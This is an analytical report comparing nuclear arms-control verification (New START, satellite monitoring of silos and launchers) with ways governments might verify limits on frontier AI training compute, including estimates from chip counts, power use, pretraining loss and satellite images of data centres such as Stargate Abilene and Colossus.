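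According to Ford, the yearly American compliance reports consistently found Russia in compliance with New START up to 2020. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says Russia complained that the United States had wrongly stopped counting 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52s after converting them so that they could no longer launch nuclear weapons. The navy had disabled four tubes on each of its 14 submarines. Russia's complaint had some basis, at least for the aircraft. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* says that the 30 converted B-52s in the active fleet could become nuclear bombers again fairly quickly, and in December 2024 President Joe Biden signed a law allowing the air force to convert them back once the treaty ended.

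### Five years without inspections

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in return.

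In March 2023, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had also stopped giving notice of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). However, Morić and Korda say that Russia and the United States were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches in 2025 under a separate 1988 agreement.

This left the United States to rely on its satellites and other intelligence. In January 2025 the State Department nevertheless judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty limits. It also saw no strategic imbalance that endangered American security.

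Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations, but it only partly supports that claim. American analysts already had nine years of inspections and about twelve years of Russian data to compare with new pictures. The judgement also covers only large-scale activity, so it does not rule out a few dozen extra warheads. And since officials found no large violation, the episode can't show how likely they would have been to notice one.

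### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied before the treaty ended. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly also discussed an informal six-month understanding, but only Russia confirmed this. The United States wants a new agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal.

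The United States has since prepared to exceed the limits but, as far as is publicly known, has not done so. On 3 March the air force tested a Minuteman III missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the air force also says it is ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and return the converted B-52s to nuclear service.

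In August, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, knew of no sign that the United States had exceeded the limits, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. At the end of October, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads, which suggests that the administration had not openly begun to do so. There is less evidence about whether Russia stayed within the limits, apart from Lavrov's promise.

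On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained neither limits nor steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The Chinese silo fields

China has never accepted limits on its missiles or exchanged data about them, so its silos are a good test of what satellites can do without any cooperation. In the summer of 2021, analysts outside the intelligence agencies used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China. They reported the first field, of more than 100 silos in the western desert, at the end of June. Korda and his colleague Hans Kristensen announced a second field in July, and another analyst reported a third in August. The US government may well have known about the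 silos already, but a few outside analysts had found one of the largest nuclear construction projects in decades while it was under way.

Finding out what was in the silos took much longer. In April 2026, a US Air Force general told Congress that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of them with missiles (Gebara 2026). Almost five years after the silos were discovered, and with access to secret intelligence, American officials publicly gave only a probable minimum.

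### Inspections without inspectors

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose that the United States and Russia keep New START's limits and resume data exchanges and notifications. The two countries would replace inspections with cooperative technical means, in which states help make weapons that are normally hidden visible to satellites. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal arrangement, and China, Britain and France could join.

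The watching side would choose a silo and a time, and the owner would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. Submarines in port would open their hatches too. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space. The owner would uncover the re-entry vehicles on the front of a missile so that the other side could count the warheads.

What a satellite can tell from all this depends on its resolution, roughly the size of the smallest detail it can pick out. Morić and Korda reproduce figures from a 1996 US government brief, which itself used older data, so they are only a rough guide:

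| Object | To detect it | To identify the exact type | To describe its size and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine or ship | 10–30 m | 0.6–1.5 m | 0.3–1 m |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1 m | 0.15 m |
| Missile site | 3 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Vehicle | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |

The best widely available commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. That is enough to count silos, submarines and bombers and usually to tell one type from another, but it may not be enough to see whether a launcher is loaded. One such image of a submarine with its hatches open shows five bumps in the tubes, which could be missile canisters or seals to keep the water out. The fins that distinguish a nuclear B-52 from a converted one are about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel.

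Government satellites can take very detailed images. In August 2019 Trump posted a secret satellite photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts worked out that the satellite had a resolution of 10 centimetres or finer. Morić and Korda think such images could show whether an open silo held a missile, if the weather was good and the owner cooperated. An owner who wanted to cheat could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo or a cover over a full one. To make cheating harder, Morić and Korda suggest lighting the inside of silos, painting missiles in distinctive colours and placing radar reflectors in empty silos.

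Satellites also have to pass over a site often enough to catch activity there. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. If satellites pass once a day at predictable times, a crew can start after one pass and finish well before the next. With a pass every eight hours, at least one would catch the crew at work. Radar satellites would help maintain that rate at night and under cloud cover.

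### What the display would not prove

A satellite can't tell whether a re-entry vehicle on display contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm a host's claim that an object was not nuclear. A country relying on satellites can only count every re-entry vehicle it sees as a warhead. This gives an upper limit on the number of warheads on that missile, provided the owner had no time to remove any before the satellite arrived.

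A limit on warheads could work this way, because a state gains little by passing off decoys as warheads. Displays could also be more frequent than inspections, since nobody has to travel. With 30 random displays a year, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the earlier example would rise from 65 to about 96 per cent.

Alternatively, the parties could avoid looking at warheads by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of them, but the number would be hard to choose. If each Trident counted as eight warheads, the submarines alone would put the United States over the limit of 1,550. If it counted as four, the navy could double its real warheads without breaking the limit.

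Mobile launchers are hard for both inspectors and satellites to count. New START gave a base one hour after an inspection was announced to stop all movement, and American inspectors saw Russia use that hour to drive launchers out. Codes painted on launchers would show which ones were at the base when a satellite passed, but not how many others were in the forest or had never received a code.

Limits on stored warheads, including short-range ones, would be the hardest to verify. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads and the United States about 200. By comparing two radar images of the same ground, analysts can detect very small changes, such as a truck's tracks on compacted sand outside a bunker. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would still miss some movements of a few weapons. Their plan for these weapons also begins with inspectors visiting places that are supposed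 to hold none, so it would not avoid inspections entirely.

The paper is not quite consistent about how well the whole scheme would work. At one point it says the scheme could provide the same transparency as New START. Elsewhere it says, more plausibly, that the scheme would at first be less likely to detect violations and might approach New START's effectiveness as analysts learned each side's routines.

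### Objections

One objection is that Russia might not be trustworthy. In *Expiration of New START*, Lavikainen (2026) argues that states should be suspicious of Russia's offer to keep to the limits informally. Morić and Korda also suggest an informal arrangement as one option, though Lavikainen was not responding to them.

Ford's history partly supports this objection. He argues that Moscow has been most willing to break agreements when relations with Washington were bad, which is when limits matter most. In the mid-2000s, Russia probably began secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, and it started flight tests in 2008. The United States did not publicly call this a violation until 2014, and Russia went on to deploy several battalions of the missile. However, a mobile cruise missile is much easier to hide than a silo. Ford also describes the treaties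 on long-range weapons, which Morić and Korda want to preserve, as the one area where Russia had consistently complied since the Cold War.

American officials also object to the limits themselves. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in February that Russia's lead in short-range weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage" that New START had ignored. These weapons are the hardest to monitor by satellite, and an agreement that counted silos and bombers almost perfectly would not address his complaint.

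A country can also stop cooperating at any time. Opening silo doors, painting codes on bombers and sending notifications all depend on its consent, and in 2023 Russia withdrew its consent to New START's reporting without formally leaving the treaty. After such a decision, satellites could still be used to count silos but not to see inside them.

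## What would a cut in frontier training compute be a cut in?

American and Soviet negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them, although warheads were the real danger. Governments that wanted to cut the compute used to train the most capable AI models would face a similar choice. They could limit the chips their companies own, the electrical power of their data centres, the number of operations those companies use for training in a year, or the size of the largest single training run. Outsiders have some chance of observing chips and power, but limits on annual training or the largest run would be closer to the purpose of such an agreement.

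### Four possible limits

| Limit on | What it would restrain | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | All large-scale AI work, including serving customers | Owners and chip sellers; outsiders in part, through sales |
| Data-centre power | The same, site by site | Owners and electricity suppliers; outsiders roughly |
| Training operations per year | All training, however companies divide it up | The company running the chips |
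| Largest single run | The most expensive new models | The company running the chips |

A limit on chips or power restricts a company's total computing capacity, but the company can still choose how much of that capacity to use for training. Suppose it uses 40 of every 100 chips for training and 60 to serve customers. If it gives up 30 of every 100, it can keep using 40 for training and serve customers with the other 30. It would lose revenue but train as much as before.

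Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their made-up example, this share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and the company uses 51 per cent to serve customers. The company could own the same chips and draw the same power throughout, so satellite images might show no change.

A limit on a company's annual training compute would let it use the whole allowance on one very large run. A limit on the size of each run would allow any number of smaller runs, and a company could also stop a run just below the limit, save the model and continue training it under a new name. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it builds on.

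Outsiders currently depend on companies to tell them about training runs. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had moved the start of its next big run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The article still argues that something moved, because Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

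Anthropic has also started publishing how it divides up its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. But even evaluators with access may not be able to show others what they saw. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

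### From chips to compute

The compute used in a training run is

C = N × F × u × t

N is the number of chips, F is the peak number of operations each can do per second, u is the share of that peak they achieve, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. It achieves much less in practice because it often waits for data from its memory or from other chips. Suppose that a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, and achieves 40 per cent of the peak:

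C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a big run even by current standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A limit of 10^26 FLOP on the largest run would therefore not have affected most of the year's Claude models. The cluster in the example could do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

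*How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate the cluster would need 100 megawatts and use 216 million kilowatt-hours over the 90 days. The chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest goes to other parts of the server, the network and cooling. In a less efficient data centre, the total might be 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 140 megawatts for the cluster.

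### From power back to compute

An outside analyst would have to work in the other direction, starting from the electricity supply:

C = E × g × u × a

E is the energy used in joules, g is the peak number of operations per joule, u is again the share of the peak achieved, and a is the share of the energy that goes to training. An H100 that draws one kilowatt has a g of 10^12. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 7.8 × 10^14 joules. If all of that energy goes to training and u is 0.4, the total is again 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

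The analyst would not know any of these values exactly. The ranges below are assumptions, and each row changes only one of them:

| Unknown | Range | Compute, in 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 85–115 megawatts | 2.6–3.6 |
| Peak operations per joule | 0.7–2 trillion | 2.2–6.2 |
| Share of peak achieved | 20–50% | 1.6–3.9 |
| Share of energy used for training | 30–100% | 0.9–3.1 |
| All four together | | 0.3–8.9 |

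The range for power uses Reeves's 15 per cent margin for the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. The range for operations per joule runs from an H100 in an inefficient building to one using 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles its speed. When all four unknowns are combined, the highest estimate is about 32 times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, but the share of peak speed achieved could alone change the estimate by a factor of 2.5. Baker and colleagues list predicting this share and the associated power use as an unsolved research problem, even for monitors with power meters inside the data centre.

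The uranium calculation had the same weakness. Analysts could estimate from outside how much electricity a plant used, but they had to guess how efficiently the machines used it, and a wrong guess could make their estimate three times too high.

AI chips are easier to assess in one respect, because Nvidia publishes the speed and power use of its chips, whereas American analysts knew little about the equipment inside Soviet plants. An analyst who learned which chips were in a building could considerably narrow the range for operations per joule. The share of electricity used for training is harder to estimate, because a data centre can use its electricity for many other things.

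Some of these errors would cancel out if the analyst only wanted to know whether compute had fallen. If a site kept the same chips and the same mix of work, using 20 per cent less power would mean roughly 20 per cent less training. But if the company installed chips that did 25 per cent more operations per joule, it could cut power by the same amount without reducing its training.

### How chips differ from fissile material

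Training doesn't use up chips, so a company that stops training to comply with an agreement keeps its whole cluster and could restart at any time. This makes breakout, a rapid move beyond an agreed limit, much easier than it would be for a country that had to rebuild a uranium plant. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that even their preferred approach, shifting compute from research to other uses, has this weakness.

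Data centre operators can also switch chips between training a model and serving its users just by loading different software. Operators of a uranium plant can switch from reactor fuel to weapon-grade material too, but they have to alter how the gas flows through the centrifuges or pass it through them again.

However, a stock of chips loses its importance much faster than a stock of uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the roughly 1,250 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium the Soviet Union had made remained a problem long after production stopped. *Our latest work*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. A country that began that year with 10 per cent of the total and bought no more chips would have ended it with about 4 per cent. A verified halt to new chips would therefore matter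 within a year or two, even if some old chips were never found.

The same page shows why an agreement would have to count H100-equivalents rather than chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, by about 65 per cent to roughly 800,000. The total computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A monitor who counted only chips would have missed part of this growth.

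Finally, unlike plutonium separation, which releases krypton-85, training releases no distinctive substance. A data centre gives off heat, but so does any building that uses a lot of electricity, and air samples would not show what the chips were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

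### Why a fixed limit weakens

The amount of fissile material in a bomb has changed fairly slowly. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and almost fifty years later the JASON scientists assumed 4 kilograms per warhead. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls much faster, as researchers find better training methods and data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gave a similar figure of about threefold a year, taken from Epoch AI. In a later review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*,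 Epoch AI says that the fall could be tenfold a year or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Suppose that a capability currently takes the 100-megawatt run in the example. This is the power that a 90-day run on the same kind of chips would need later:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
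|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 100 MW | 56 MW | 31 MW | 17 MW |
| 3-fold | 100 MW | 33 MW | 11 MW | 4 MW |
| 10-fold | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |

Better chips would reduce the power further. *How to Catch a GPU* says that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may fail below that. If the power needed for a hidden run fell threefold each year, it would reach that level in just over two years. The paper concludes that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden sites becomes impractical before controlling known sites or tracking new chips does.

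A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a more direct measurement, though on a very small model. Volunteers compete to train the model to a set level of performance on standardised hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold speedup in roughly two years, or nearly sixfold a year. Many of the gains may not carry over to large models.

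Some improvements, however, work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a method that saves only 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A hidden project with a small cluster would miss much of that benefit, and a limit on large runs would slow the search for such methods.

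The search for such innovations would continue, though. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. A treaty monitor could not reliably find every cluster that small.

### The jump in pretraining progress in 2026

The most striking recent evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how bad its predictions are. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 0.99 means p was typically about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

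In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its models since GPT-3.5, using text from its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. On these lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

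Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so algorithms were not necessarily improving seven times as fast. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the jump mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that METR should have defaulted to the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. The measurement may also be imperfect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though he doubts it.

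gw's explanation would be bad news for a compute limit. If research can pile up unused for two years and then produce a sudden jump, it could also pile up while an agreement was in force. A country that broke the limit would then gain much more than the extra compute alone would suggest. And whatever caused the jump, negotiators who had set a limit using the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have found it out of date within months.

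Pachocki proposes that companies instead agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. A company could not use a better algorithm to evade this limit, because loss measures the result of pretraining, not the effort. But nobody can measure loss from outside, so a monitor would have to run the model on an agreed set of text or trust the company's figure. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could manipulate the measure. In their deliberately silly example, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss.

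### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to make models better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

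A limit on loss could miss large gains in capability, as OpenAI's models show. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit set between its loss and o3's would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

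In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in models anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best models overall. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that this holds for the leading companies too, but if it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

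Reinforcement learning also makes a limit on training compute harder to define, because much of the work is generating text, which is also what a model does when it answers customers. By a common approximation, generating a token takes two operations for each parameter in the model, and learning from it takes six. If a company learned from every token it generated, generation would make up a quarter of the operations. If it discarded nine-tenths of the tokens and learned from the rest, generation would make up 77 per cent, all of which would be missed by an agreement that counted only the learning step.

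If the agreement counted generation as well, it would have to separate practice attempts from answers to customers. Some answers belong in both categories, since companies can train on their customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen therefore give these conversations their own category in the reports they want companies to publish.

The capacity to generate practice material is also growing faster than computing capacity, because generation depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two clusters with the same peak speed could therefore produce very different amounts of practice material.

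### How useful is the nuclear analogy?

The nuclear analogy works best for the machines. Advanced AI training and uranium enrichment both need specialised equipment, large buildings and a lot of electricity, at least when the enrichment plant uses diffusion. Both have civilian uses that a government will want to protect. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. This should make new chips easier to track than new centrifuges, which several countries have built for themselves.

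The comparison between fissile material and AI compute works much less well for what the machines produce. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, and a state that wants twice as many bombs needs roughly twice as much of it, whereas a company can copy a finished model as often as it likes. A cut in training therefore does nothing about the models a company already has. There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Nobody can say how many training operations make a model dangerous, and any number chosen now would probably be too high in a few years.

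The most important difference is that better algorithms can replace compute, while every bomb design needs fissile material. This is a strong argument against a permanent limit of, say, 10^26 FLOP. It is a weaker argument against a limit that falls every year, or against an agreement meant to last only two or three years, during which large clusters would still have a big advantage.

If governments couldn't send inspectors, they would have good reason to limit total capacity, measured in H100-equivalents and checked roughly against power. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) acknowledge that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as work on capabilities. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for serving outside users.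 Outside monitors could not tell these uses from capabilities work, so a limit they could check would have to cut safety research and outside service too.

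## What can satellites, power records and chip sales show about private AI data centres?

A limit on total AI computing capacity would be of little use unless each government could estimate how much the others have. Much of the evidence is already public, because investors, reporters and nearby residents want it too. Epoch AI publishes a map of 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak electricity demand.

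Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It covered about 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The newer estimate is rough, but a private research group with no inspectors or spy satellites has located a large part of the world's AI computing capacity.

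The kinds of evidence differ in what they measure and who can get hold of them:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who can obtain it | Must the host country cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, construction | Anyone who can pay | No |
| Radar images | Buildings and construction, including at night and through cloud | Anyone who can pay | No |
| Thermal images | Heat from roofs and cooling equipment | Anyone who can pay | No |
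| Grid and utility records | Electricity supplied to a site | The utility and its government; sometimes the public | Usually |
| Permits and company filings | Planned power, generators, opening dates | Anyone, where authorities publish them | It has to allow publication |
| Chip sales and customs records | Chips sold or shipped, and roughly to whom | Sellers and customs offices; outsiders can estimate | Not for imported chips |
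| Human sources | Plans, owners, intended use | Journalists, intelligence services, treaty monitors | No, but it can discourage them |

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre has to get rid of that heat outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts use this to estimate the site's power. They buy satellite images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, identify the type of cooling equipment, and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then gives the amount of heat each unit can remove. The rest is two formulas:

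IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead is a little more than 1, because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

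One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, a difference of about 1% from the model's estimate.

Cooling capacity is an imperfect guide to power, though. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building. An analyst who had only the picture of the cooling towers and assumed a normal overhead would have estimated more than twice that. Google may have installed far more cooling than its servers need.

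Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the model's cooling estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI found that the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence, such as the number of chips at a site. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those values, so the comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy. A further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

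Analysts can also mistake one kind of equipment for another. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Working through Abilene

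Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is a good example because there is so much evidence about it besides satellite images. OpenAI uses the site, and the cloud company Oracle owns the chips. The images show eight large buildings with rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans.

Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's total power per building, some from its cooling and chip models and others from direct reports of the site's capacity. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the IT power as 103 megawatts per building, which the site's developer, Crusoe, had reported. Dividing 147 by 103 gives a PUE of about 1.43, close to the usual assumption of 1.4.

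The next step is to convert power into computing capacity. The first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, so each chip, with its share of the servers and network, takes about 2.1 kilowatts. Each does roughly 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, which makes about 127,000 H100-equivalents:

| | One building | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Total power, lowest estimate | 139 MW | 1,112 MW |
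| Total power, Epoch AI's choice | 147 MW | 1,176 MW |
| Total power, highest estimate | 190 MW | 1,520 MW |
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Computing capacity in H100-equivalents | 127,000 | 1.02 million |

If an analyst had estimated the same 824 megawatts from the cooling equipment alone, with an error of up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure would probably be between about 590 and 1,150 megawatts. Even if the analyst guessed the chips correctly, that range would correspond to between 730,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Having eight buildings to examine wouldn't reduce the error, because they use the same chillers and a mistake about one would apply to all of them.

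Oracle has since confirmed most of the total. In September 2026, one of its executives told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined capacity of 618 megawatts, an average of 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, based on how long the earlier ones took.

The images were less reliable for showing when each building began operating. The third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March, but four weeks later Oracle said that only 200 megawatts were operational, which is about the capacity of the first two. Epoch AI now dates the start of operations in the other two to late May. Anyone who relied on the March image would have doubled their estimate of the site's operating capacity about two months too early.

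All these figures are also for capacity rather than actual use. Epoch AI says that large AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. If Oracle switched off a quarter of the chips at Abilene, the chillers would still be there, and a capacity estimate based on them would not change.

### Comparing images with company announcements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers two sites, one under construction and one running, using mainly optical satellite images. The imagery analyst who studied them had also worked on Epoch AI's map.

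The site under construction was at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. The analyst compared Khazna's announcements with images from May 2024 to November 2025. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before, with ten-metre pixels, shows the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been still nearing completion that August.

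Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. In April it said it would finish the first phase in December 2026, a date that fits the images much better. The analyst accepts that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Either way, a government that relied on company announcements could have been wrong by more than a year.

The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had about 200,000 chips. The analyst identified three electrical substations. The local utility had published capacities for two of them, and the analyst inferred that the third could supply about 150 megawatts because it was about the same size as one with that rating. The estimate was correct, but the utility had already announced the figure, so this was not a blind test. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200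 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

The gas turbines at Colossus are a more encouraging case. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Treaty monitors would do something quite similar, counting large objects in the open at a known address and checking the count against a stated limit. A foreign government could keep the aircraft out, but according to the study, satellite images could also have shown the turbines.

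Both sites were large and already well known. The analyst doubts that optical images are much use for finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look like any others. The images also can't show the chips inside, and clouds often block the view. The study leaves radar and thermal images to future research.

### Heat

Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is running, which the Abilene images showed poorly. The sensors that American researchers once tested on uranium plants had pixels 120 metres wide, too coarse for many buildings. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres, so a building 50 metres wide would be about 14 pixels across. SatVu began selling the satellite's images on 29 June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

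SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that heat from chillers and substations can reveal when a data centre starts operating. This is advertising, but the physics is sound. Scher and Thiergart suggest also checking whether a building stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day, as a data centre may because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. They think governments could have the method ready in less than a year.

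Heat does not show what kind of computing a building is doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* includes a SatVu image of rows of hot buildings at a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A Bitcoin mine contains no AI chips, but like an AI data centre, it turns a great deal of electricity into heat day and night.

### Electricity records and permits

A utility's meter measures a site's electricity use far more accurately than anyone can estimate it from cooling fans. The utility in Memphis published its figures for Colossus because local people were worried about the supply, but foreign monitors would normally need to get such records from the utility or its government. Utility records also leave out electricity that a site generates itself, and both Colossus and Abilene have their own gas turbines.

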